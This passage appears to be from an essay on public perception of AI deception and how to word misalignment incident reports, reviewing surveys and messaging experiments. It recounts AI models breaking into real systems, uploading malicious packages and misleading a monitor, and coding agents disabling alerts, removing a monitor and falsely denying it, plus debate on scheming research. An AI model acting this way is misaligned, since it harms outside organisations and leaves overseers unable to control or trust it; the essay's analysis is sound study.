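These findings can be reconciled if people use "lie" for a kind of behaviour while denying that the machine wanted anything, as they might when they say a bathroom scale is lying. That would explain why one of Banks's interviewees used the language of deception about an invented flying dog while also explaining that AI only predicts text. Rosero and colleagues' results also fit, because they asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, not whether the robot meant to deceive. Zhan and colleagues' interviewees described misleading answers while denying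 any intention behind them, though the researchers had supplied the word "deceptive".

Kneer's results don't fit, because he asked about intention directly and most people attributed it to the robot. Since 92% said the robot lied and 85% said it intended to deceive, at least 7% must have thought it lied without intending to deceive. But the same was true of at least 9% of those who read about the human, so the pattern isn't specific to machines.

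In the version where Ken accidentally tells the truth, fewer than 20% of participants thought he had actually deceived the guest, yet 64% said the robot had lied. This is even harder to explain if "lie" describes only the misleading effect of what the robot said. People were judging what the robot was trying to do.

The findings may still be partly compatible, because people may accept that a machine intends to mislead someone as part of a job while denying that it has wants of its own. Ken misleads the guest to protect Mary's afternoon, and Kneer didn't ask participants whether the robot wanted anything for itself. People did blame the power-seeking AI in Carro and Lagnado's story, which had a goal of its own, but they may have accepted that goal only because it was part of the story.

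Whether people think a machine can lie may also depend on how it is presented. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 participants watched one of three short videos about language models, or no video, and then judged which mental capacities the models might have, such as forming intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Presenting the models as companions affected their answers. Kneer presented his robot as a named employee, and people might be less likely to see an intention to deceive if a text box gave the same false answer.

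## Reported incidents and the dispute over how to describe them

Kneer told participants what his robot receptionist knew when it gave a false answer. People who read about a real incident instead get a company's account of what its system did, often shortened by a journalist, and even the company may be unsure what the system "knew". Two disclosures from 2026 show how much readers' interpretation then depends on the wording. One was about Claude models that broke into real computer systems during tests, and the other was about OpenAI agents that weakened the software monitoring them. Readers could take either incident as a malfunction, a sign of motive or a human mistake.

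### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. In four incidents, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

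Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) and wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. On this account, people made the mistake, and the model acted reasonably on false information. McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He had called an earlier OpenAI break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents.

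In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and changed its description. It now judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning had been biased, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and they had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic also regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed", because those claims relied on what the model wrote about itself.

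The new description is based on experiments. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The researchers then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the target was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

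Mythos 5 did respond to blunter messages. When the output included an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues what it was already doing.

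The term "momentum" makes the behavior sound like a malfunction. Other results are more suggestive of a motive, since the model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small and found no attempt to conceal actions in these four cases. There were also human mistakes, including the open connection. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now thinks this was a mistake.

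These explanations are compatible. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some of them carried on after seeing evidence that the systems were real. This kind of behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there as well. The September assessment doesn't cover that test, so its finding about concealment doesn't apply to it.

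Outside commentators were less careful. The technology site TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue", which suggests rebellion, but the models were still trying to finish the exercise Anthropic had set. Constellation Research asked in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was marketing, and pointed out that the hacks wouldn't have happened without prompting. This is true, but the prompts had asked for an attack on a fictional company.

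### Agents that weakened their monitoring

OpenAI's October report describes incidents during ordinary programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent repairing software on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In a second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the code would match an example, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

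OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for it. It was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Headline writers mostly chose the second possibility or something close to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) added in its headline that the agents "then lied about it", though only one agent had made a false denial. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, used a milder phrase that fits the reported facts better, since both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

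The news reports don't give enough information to tell whether the denial was a lie. Ward and colleagues proposed a behavioural test of belief, under which the agent lied if it would otherwise have acted as though the monitor was gone. If it had lost track of its own edit, the denial was a mistake. The agent had considered the monitor earlier, which makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

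"Benign" is also a claim about motive, and it could reassure people more than the facts justify. The security team misses the same alerts whether an agent switched them off out of excessive diligence or to avoid detection. A reader might also blame OpenAI for giving agents the ability to remove their own monitors, which the company says it is making harder to do.

Companies also influence public understanding by deciding which incidents to report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't told the public, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Company wording isn't always self-serving, though, since Anthropic's second description of its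 incidents was harsher than its first.

### The ape-language comparison

Researchers also disagree about how to describe this kind of behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute. They take the risk seriously, and they think weak studies will make it harder to establish whether it is real.

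They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase. But they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance, and they had raised her like a child, which made it hard to stay detached. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

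Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model, which couldn't browse the web.

They also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. For example, a model instructed both to solve as many problems as possible and to let itself be shut down might sometimes ignore the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, but the model may just be following conflicting instructions inconsistently. It might be equally inconsistent in a harmless comparison case, where it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

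Finally, Summerfield and colleagues think researchers often describe results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. In one study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

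The search for memorable examples can make the problem worse. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, asked the public for cases of misbehaving AI that would resonate with non-technical audiences, and gave awards to nine of the 295 entries. Nine examples chosen this way can show that such misbehavior is possible, but not how often it happens. To their credit, they published all the entries and marked suggestive wording in the winning prompts.

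The comparison with apes has limits, which Summerfield and colleagues partly concede, since chimpanzees weren't becoming more capable every few months as AI models are. Some of the criticisms in the researchers' article also don't apply to the 2026 incidents, which happened after it was published. Nobody designed Anthropic's tests to tempt a model into attacking real companies, and Anthropic followed up its anecdotes with controlled comparisons.

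Anthropic also reported how many runs it had searched, though this figure is easy to misread. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But few of those runs are likely to have presented the model with the same situation. When Anthropic recreated a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The behaviour was rare across all tests but common in the circumstances that produced it. (The recreations were simulations, so the rates on the real internet could differ.)

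### Standards for humanlike claims

Researchers who use words such as "deception" need to say what evidence would justify them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of evidence in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. Behavioural evidence establishes what a model does and how often, in a stated setting and by a stated measure. Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect. Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, and requires researchers to change the suspected cause and test other explanations.

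The two companies' disclosures provide different amounts of each:

| Kind of evidence | Anthropic's break-ins | OpenAI's monitoring cases |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Seven runs in four incidents, plus rates in recreated tests | Two detailed cases, plus several of agents launching software with monitoring off |
| Functional | Real systems compromised, but only simulations show how reliably | Alerts and a monitor disabled, with no published rate |
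| Causal-mechanistic | Partial: edited transcripts changed what Mythos 5 did, but the training cause is unknown | None yet |

By this standard, nobody is justified in saying that OpenAI's agents were trying to escape oversight or that they were harmlessly overzealous, because both are claims about why the agents acted. OpenAI was right to call the second explanation only a possibility.

Gupta and colleagues' own experiments show why the standards matter. Some studies train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and find that it then misbehaves in unrelated conversations. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from one such model using different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on unpopular but harmless artistic tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reported a rate of 6%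 without comparing it to a harmlessly trained model might therefore have found little more than the effect of unusual training.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people used calls for more evidence to delay tobacco regulation long after the harms were clear. They answer that behavioural evidence already justifies monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting. A government can act on uncertain evidence as long as nobody describes it as settled. They also accept that words like "deception" help policymakers understand a risk quickly, and ask only that each study define them.

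### Whether the inner state matters

A different reply is that harmful, goal-directed behaviour matters whatever is going on inside the system. Many people in the field already define the problem this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. It calls the chatbot misaligned because nobody had intended such outputs, whether or not the chatbot felt any hostility.

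In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model completing its task by getting around restrictions in a way the user obviously wouldn't want as the most classic alignment failure. He compares the model to a genie that knows what you meant but doesn't care. Such a system can cause harm without malice or ambition if it pursues its task and gives too little weight to everything else.

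The reply is right about harm, since a company whose database Claude entered has the same problem whether or not Claude "wanted" anything. But "inner state" can mean either what a system feels or the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Whether the system feels a desire makes no obvious difference to what it will do next, but the mechanism makes a large difference. If OpenAI's agents removed monitors because they misread instructions, clearer instructions might solve the problem. If training had given them a general tendency to avoid monitoring, they might obey the new instructions and find another way to avoid it. Summerfield and colleagues make the related point that a dangerous capability is less worrying in a fully compliant model, because people can tell such a model what to do.

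It is also hard to keep claims about the mind out of a behavioural description. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores agents on overreach and deception. It defines deception as the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, which an investigator can look for in the logs. But its definition of overreach is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. Anthropic's researchers struggled with the same problem and sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

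### Two opposite conclusions from the same belief

Someone outside the field might settle the matter with a general belief about machines, such as the belief that AI has no feelings. Slightly different versions of this belief can lead people to dismiss a warning about misalignment ("it is only a program, so it cannot want anything") or to accept it ("it is cold and logical, so it will not care about us").

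The two responses differ on whether the machine has agency. People who give the first think it has neither agency nor feelings, so they expect harm only from bugs or human misuse. People who give the second think it can plan and pursue goals but, because it has no feelings, lacks the sympathy that might restrain a human. Participants in an early study of mind perception saw a robot in a similar way. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, they placed a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but gave it about as much capacity for feeling as a dead person.

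Each response contains a mistake. The chess program is a counterexample to the first, because it pursues a goal without feeling any desire. The second rests on the false assumption that concern for people has to come from emotion. Developers can train an unfeeling system to avoid harming people, although the 2026 incidents show that they don't always succeed. Indifference alone also doesn't make a system dangerous, since a calculator is indifferent to people too.

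Belief in AI objectivity could lower or raise concern about misalignment, depending on which part of it a person has in mind. Someone who thinks AI has no motives has a direct reason to dismiss talk of misalignment. Someone who thinks AI is neutral may also be reassured, because a neutral machine seems unlikely to work against anyone. The belief that AI is logical and unemotional could have either effect, because people may imagine such a machine as a reliable tool or as a ruthless planner.

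Neither picture fits Claude Mythos 5 very well, because its reasoning was poor. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. Its written reasoning also misled another AI model that Anthropic used as a monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. People who assume that AI is logical, whether this comforts or frightens them, might not expect a system to reason its way to a convenient mistake and mislead its monitor too.

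Research on public opinion offers some evidence of both responses. Most of the ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed said it couldn't deceive intentionally because it wasn't conscious. But one of the people who offered metaphors for AI worried that a logical machine would lack empathy and morality. In Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues' survey, most Americans thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it, which suggests that a lack of feeling isn't what frightens them most. Polls showing widespread fear of AI don't show which response is more common, because pollsters didn't ask people why they were afraid.

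### The missing study

No study seems to have measured whether people who believe AI is objective are more or less likely to accept a report of misalignment. The idea that this belief matters is inferred from research on bias and deception. People were less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased person, seemingly in part because they saw less prejudice in the algorithm, so they might also be less alarmed by a misaligned system if they see no motive in it. But most people in Kneer's study accepted that a robot intended to deceive, and people in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed an AI for choosing to rob a bank, at least when the stories stated what the machine thought or decided.

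Research on online comments doesn't fill the gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracks which AI harms people discuss on Reddit and finds surges after particular model releases or updates, but it doesn't measure whether those people think AI is objective. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches online posts for real incidents, using terms such as "alarming", "frighten" and "can't believe". These terms are sensible for finding incidents, but they would tend to miss posts by people who read about an incident and dismissed it because they believe software can't want anything.

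A direct test would measure the four beliefs separately, preferably some days before participants read about an incident. Researchers would then ask participants whether the system had pursued something nobody intended, how worried they were, and what they thought the company should do. Averages alone could hide an effect. Suppose 100 people firmly believe that AI has no feelings, and a report makes 50 of them one point less worried and the other 50 one point more worried. The average change is zero, although the belief may have affected everyone.

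Researchers would also have to ask people for their reasons, since the same low rating for concern can reflect different beliefs. One reader might dismiss Anthropic's disclosure as marketing but accept the same report from an independent investigator. Another might reject it from anyone because they think a program can't want anything.

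## What experiments say about communicating AI risk

No one has tested whether belief in AI objectivity affects how people respond to a report of misalignment, but researchers have tested several ways of writing about AI. Most of these tests concern bias or AI in general. They suggest that people respond more to the content of a text than to whether it describes AI in human terms, and that people can learn from an explanation without changing their judgment.

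### Humanlike wording

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public about what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes people's views. In the study, 815 US residents answered questions about AI before and after reading extracts from three published articles.

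Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. The researchers wrote two versions for each topic, one with humanlike wording and one without. Both versions about language models said that nobody fully understands them, but the humanlike wording was how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain wording was "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read a packet that warned of AI's dangers and compared AI with nuclear weapons.

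The questions covered five subjects:

- **Responsibility:** whether the user, the developer or the AI itself is most responsible when AI causes harm.
- **Control:** whether humans might lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn it off.
- **Work:** whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts.
- **Safety testing:** how far testing can prevent harm.
- **Society:** whether AI's overall effect is good or bad.

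Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{10}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the text has an effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the text has no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there isn't, and a factor of 1/5 means the reverse. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a factor of 1/5, put the chance of an effect at 1 in 6. Researchers usually treat anything between 1/3 and 3 as too weak to settle the matter. Bayes factors are useful here because they can separate "no effect" from "not enough data", which an ordinary significance test can't do.

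The five subjects produced 13 measures, one of them a summary of six others. The table counts how many pointed each way:

| Comparison | Effect | No effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike or plain wording, both topics combined | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Humanlike or plain wording, language models | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Humanlike or plain wording, recommendation systems | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Before and after the warning | 2 | 3 | 8 |

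Humanlike wording therefore had little or no immediate effect on opinion. The one exception, on whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was weak. But for language models alone, the results were inconclusive on some measures, including loss of control and the AI's own responsibility, the two closest to misalignment. The evidence of no effect on those two comes from combining the results for language models with those for recommendation systems, which few people fear will escape human control.

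Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that humanlike descriptions didn't change people's trust in AI systems overall. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) found that calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no overall difference. Neither study rules out effects that depend on the technology or the exact words.

Hou and colleagues' experiment lasted a single sitting, about 38 minutes on average, so it can't show the effect of years of headlines about machines that "want" things. The texts were also neutral explainers, and saying that a model "makes decisions" in an explainer is milder than saying that it "lied" in a report of something it did wrong. When Bigman and colleagues described a sexist algorithm as humanlike, for example, people saw more prejudice in it, though they were no angrier. Hou and colleagues' result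 is a good reason to doubt that removing every "thinks" from an explainer will change readers' minds, but it is much weaker evidence about how to word an accusation.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Reading the warning packet made people more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 36.87). The results were inconclusive on whether it also made them more likely to believe that humans could lose control of AI.

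The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. If the later questions invited more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. This problem affects the result for the warning group, which the researchers compared only with itself. The comparison between humanlike and plain wording avoids it because both groups answered the same questions at each stage. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is more trustworthy.

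People also used more humanlike language about a chatbot after reading the warning. The paper calls the evidence for this "strong", but the Bayes factor is 2.671, and the paper calls a slightly larger one "weak" in the next paragraph.

A live event also seems to have changed views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by one answer category, from 50% to 70%.

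Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. These groups are tiny, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. There was no comparison group, and about half of the roughly 180 people who came are missing from the results. The survey shows that a talk can shift a receptive audience's estimates, at least right after the talk.

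How a writer frames AI can also affect support for developing it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found in a nationally representative survey that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing film robots did not affect support by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

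### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

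The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points. In the second, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter if they occurred fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This decrease narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

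This is fairly good evidence that an individual reader can worry about both. The ratings don't show whether institutions can, because a participant can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, while a newspaper has limited front-page space and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether stories about catastrophe draw away funding and regulators' attention.

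### Explaining where bias comes from

Someone who thinks software is neutral might change their mind after learning that it copies people's past decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this with 716 Americans in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025). All read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than equally qualified White ones. Some first read that American employers had long discriminated against Black applicants and still did. Separately, some read that the algorithm had learned from the company's past decisions, and some also read that it would therefore repeat any bias in them.

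The history of discrimination had no effect on average, because it moved people in opposite directions. The table shows how fair participants considered the algorithm's scores, from −3 (very unfair) to +3 (very fair):

| Participants | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| Other racial groups | −1.56 | −1.17 |

After reading the history, both groups still considered the algorithm unfair, but White participants now rated it as less fair than participants from other groups did, reversing the earlier order. The two groups' shifts differed significantly. The fall among White participants was not quite significant on its own, though it was on a similar measure of how fair the algorithm's method was. White participants also became more inclined to say that the company should stop using the algorithm, while participants from other groups became less inclined.

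Surprisingly, a reminder of racism made members of minority groups view a racist algorithm more favourably. Lima and colleagues suggest that the reminder drew attention to prejudiced human recruiters and made the algorithm look better by comparison. That would fit Pethig and Kroenung's finding that women were more willing to let an algorithm judge them when the alternative was a man. The explanation is still a guess, and the result may not be robust. In their two other experiments, on hiring and bail, Lima and colleagues told people that such decisions were systemically unjust and found no effect on opinions of algorithms that favour marginalised groups. Those texts didn't name any race, which might explain the difference.

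The explanation of how the algorithm learned did make people agree more strongly that algorithms repeat human bias. Agreement, also on a scale from −3 to +3, rose from 1.25 to 1.84 when people read that the algorithm had learned from past decisions, and to 2.01 when they also read that it would repeat the bias in those decisions. But on average they did not consider the algorithm less fair or trust it less. Their ratings may have had little room to fall, since everyone already knew that the algorithm discriminated.

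The explanation did change whom people blamed. Among those who hadn't read the history, learning that the algorithm had copied past decisions lowered blame for the developers from 5.70 to 5.00 out of 7 and raised blame for the company using it from 4.85 to 5.33. This makes sense, because the company had made those decisions. For a misaligned language model, the same kind of explanation might shift blame toward the developer, since the developer does most of the training.

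### Messages that calm the wrong fear

The most extensive work on messages about AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) finds that people tend to see technology as objective and therefore blame harm on whoever misused it. It recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explaining that people are involved at every stage, and saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases.

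The measured effects are small. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults from opt-in panels. The "amplifies" message lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4% compared with people who read nothing. Messages about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%. The researchers tested 32 messages on several outcomes each and applied the usual 5% significance threshold to every comparison, so some of the significant effects could be due to chance. The surveys ended in March 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots.

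The recommended sentence that matters most for alignment says that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", and is meant to be added to the definition of AI. In focus groups and interviews, people who had worried about AI taking over seemed reassured after hearing it, and began to talk about AI as something humans control. The FrameWorks Institute counts that as a success because it wants people to think about discrimination instead of "dystopian" futures. It also warns that the sentence might reinforce the idea that AI is objective and free of error, and advises using it only alongside messages about biased data and human involvement.

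Telling people that AI isn't conscious reassures them, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain misalignment. A system can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious, so the statement gives people no good reason to stop worrying about that. It seems to reassure them by encouraging them to infer "no motives" from "no feelings", and the chess program is a counterexample to that inference. Participants who had been imagining a resentful robot weren't necessarily wrong to relax. But the same true statement could help a campaigner against biased software and hinder one against misaligned AI.

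### Advice for people who write about AI risk

None of these experiments tested a report of a real misalignment incident, so advice about such reports has to rely on research on other subjects. In the table, "tested" means an experiment varied this part of a message about AI, "inferred" means the advice follows from related findings, and "untested" means the advice is based mainly on argument.

| Advice | Support |
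|---|---|
| Explain how training produced the behaviour | Tested, for bias |
| Name who is responsible | Tested, with mixed results |
| State the behaviour, its conditions and its frequency | Inferred |
| Don't replace "neutral" with "malicious" | Inferred |
| Say that the behaviour requires no feelings | Untested |
| Say what is uncertain | Untested |

An explanation of training is worth including because it improves understanding, but writers shouldn't expect it to alarm anyone. It is also the easiest item to get wrong, because developers often don't know which part of training caused a behaviour, and a plausible story about rewards can be mistaken for a finding. If the cause is unknown, writers should say so.

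Naming the people responsible corrects the idea that AI runs itself, according to the FrameWorks surveys, but it may not change whom readers blame. Hou and colleagues compared two texts about recommendation systems. In the plain text, companies "use them to strongly influence" what people buy, while in the humanlike text the systems themselves influence people. Readers of the two versions gave developers about the same share of responsibility. Naming the company in a report is still worthwhile because readers learn who can fix the problem.

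A report should include how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. In Anthropic's tests, harmful runs like the break-ins were rare overall but common when the company recreated one of the faulty exercises. Giving readers only one of these rates would mislead them.

Suggesting that AI is hostile may be a poor way to challenge the belief that it is neutral. Hostility is a claim about why a system acted, and in most incidents nobody has the evidence for it. People do react to hostility, as Bigman and colleagues found when they attributed a biased algorithm to a sexist company. But suspicion doesn't reliably make people better judges, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they tested warnings about ChatGPT's political bias.

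The FrameWorks interviews suggest that telling readers "AI isn't conscious" can mislead them, because some conclude that it can't act against anyone. "It doesn't need feelings to do this" is just as true and rules out that conclusion. People may accept it, since most participants in Rosero and colleagues' study called a robot deceptive after reading that it had no feelings. But nobody appears to have compared the effects of the two sentences.

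None of these message experiments tested whether admitting uncertainty makes a report more credible or easier to dismiss. The reason to admit uncertainty is that it makes the report more accurate. With a more cautious first report, Anthropic would also not have had to take back its claims about what Claude believed.

### Rewriting "the AI lied to its makers"

Suppose an editor has the headline "The AI lied to its makers" for one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent removed a monitor and then denied it. An accurate notice at the time could have read:

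> While moving a program, an OpenAI coding agent removed a safety monitor to make the code match an example, then falsely told the user that it had not removed it. OpenAI discovered the case on 6 October. It has not published how often its agents do this, and it does not yet know whether this one was following instructions too eagerly or avoiding oversight. An agent can do either without having feelings. OpenAI is responsible for the agent's access to the monitor and says it is making monitors harder to remove.

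"The AI" becomes "an OpenAI coding agent" because readers may picture anything from a chatbot to the Terminator when they hear "AI". "Its makers" becomes "the user", the person who received the false answer.

The notice replaces "lied" with what the agent said and the fact that it was false. Kneer's experiment suggests that readers would accept that a machine can lie, but OpenAI hadn't established whether this denial was a lie or a mistake, and the new wording is true in both cases.

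The notice also mentions the removal of the monitor, which the headline omits. That is arguably the more serious half of the story, because other problems can go unseen without a monitor. The stated reason, matching an example, describes the circumstances but is not presented as a full explanation of the agent's behaviour. The notice doesn't mention training because OpenAI hadn't traced the behaviour to anything in particular.

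To keep readers from guessing at the frequency, the notice says that OpenAI hasn't published one. It gives both explanations OpenAI was considering, because mentioning only the eager agent would reassure people too much and mentioning only the evasive one would accuse the agent without proof. The sentence about feelings is for readers who think that software can't want to avoid oversight and therefore can't do it. The last sentence tells readers who controls the agent's access, without suggesting that someone at OpenAI told it to remove the monitor.

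A notice is far longer than the headline it replaces, and few people will read all of it. The headline "OpenAI agent removed safety monitor, then denied it" is nearly as short as the original and contains no claim about what the agent knew.

### Does careful wording make serious events sound minor?

One objection to careful language is that companies already use it to describe their failures, and it tends to suit them. Examples are Anthropic's "operational failure" and OpenAI's "benign". People who read that an AI "lied" will see at once that something is wrong, while "provided an inaccurate status report" sounds like a routine technical fault. If people are already less outraged when an algorithm does wrong, bland wording could make them care even less. Researchers' dispute over words such as "scheming" is partly about this risk.

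The objection is right about bland wording, but bland wording is usually also vague. "The model uploaded a malicious package, and 15 outside systems installed it" sounds worse than "an operational failure", and it describes what happened without attributing a mental state to the model. A writer can keep an event serious by putting the consequence first and using plain verbs such as "removed", "denied" and "broke into". Hou and colleagues' results offer some support, since changing the subject matter shifted opinion and changing the style hardly did. They didn't test incident reports, so a precise notice might still alarm people less than the word "lied".

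If so, the extra alarm probably doesn't justify a claim that writers can't yet support, because a company that later shows its agent made an innocent mistake can use the false accusation to discredit the rest of the report, including what it says about the missing monitor. By the same standard, a company can't call the behaviour benign before it knows the cause. If an investigation shows that the agent was still keeping track of the missing monitor when it denied removing it, the notice should say "lied" because the word is accurate.
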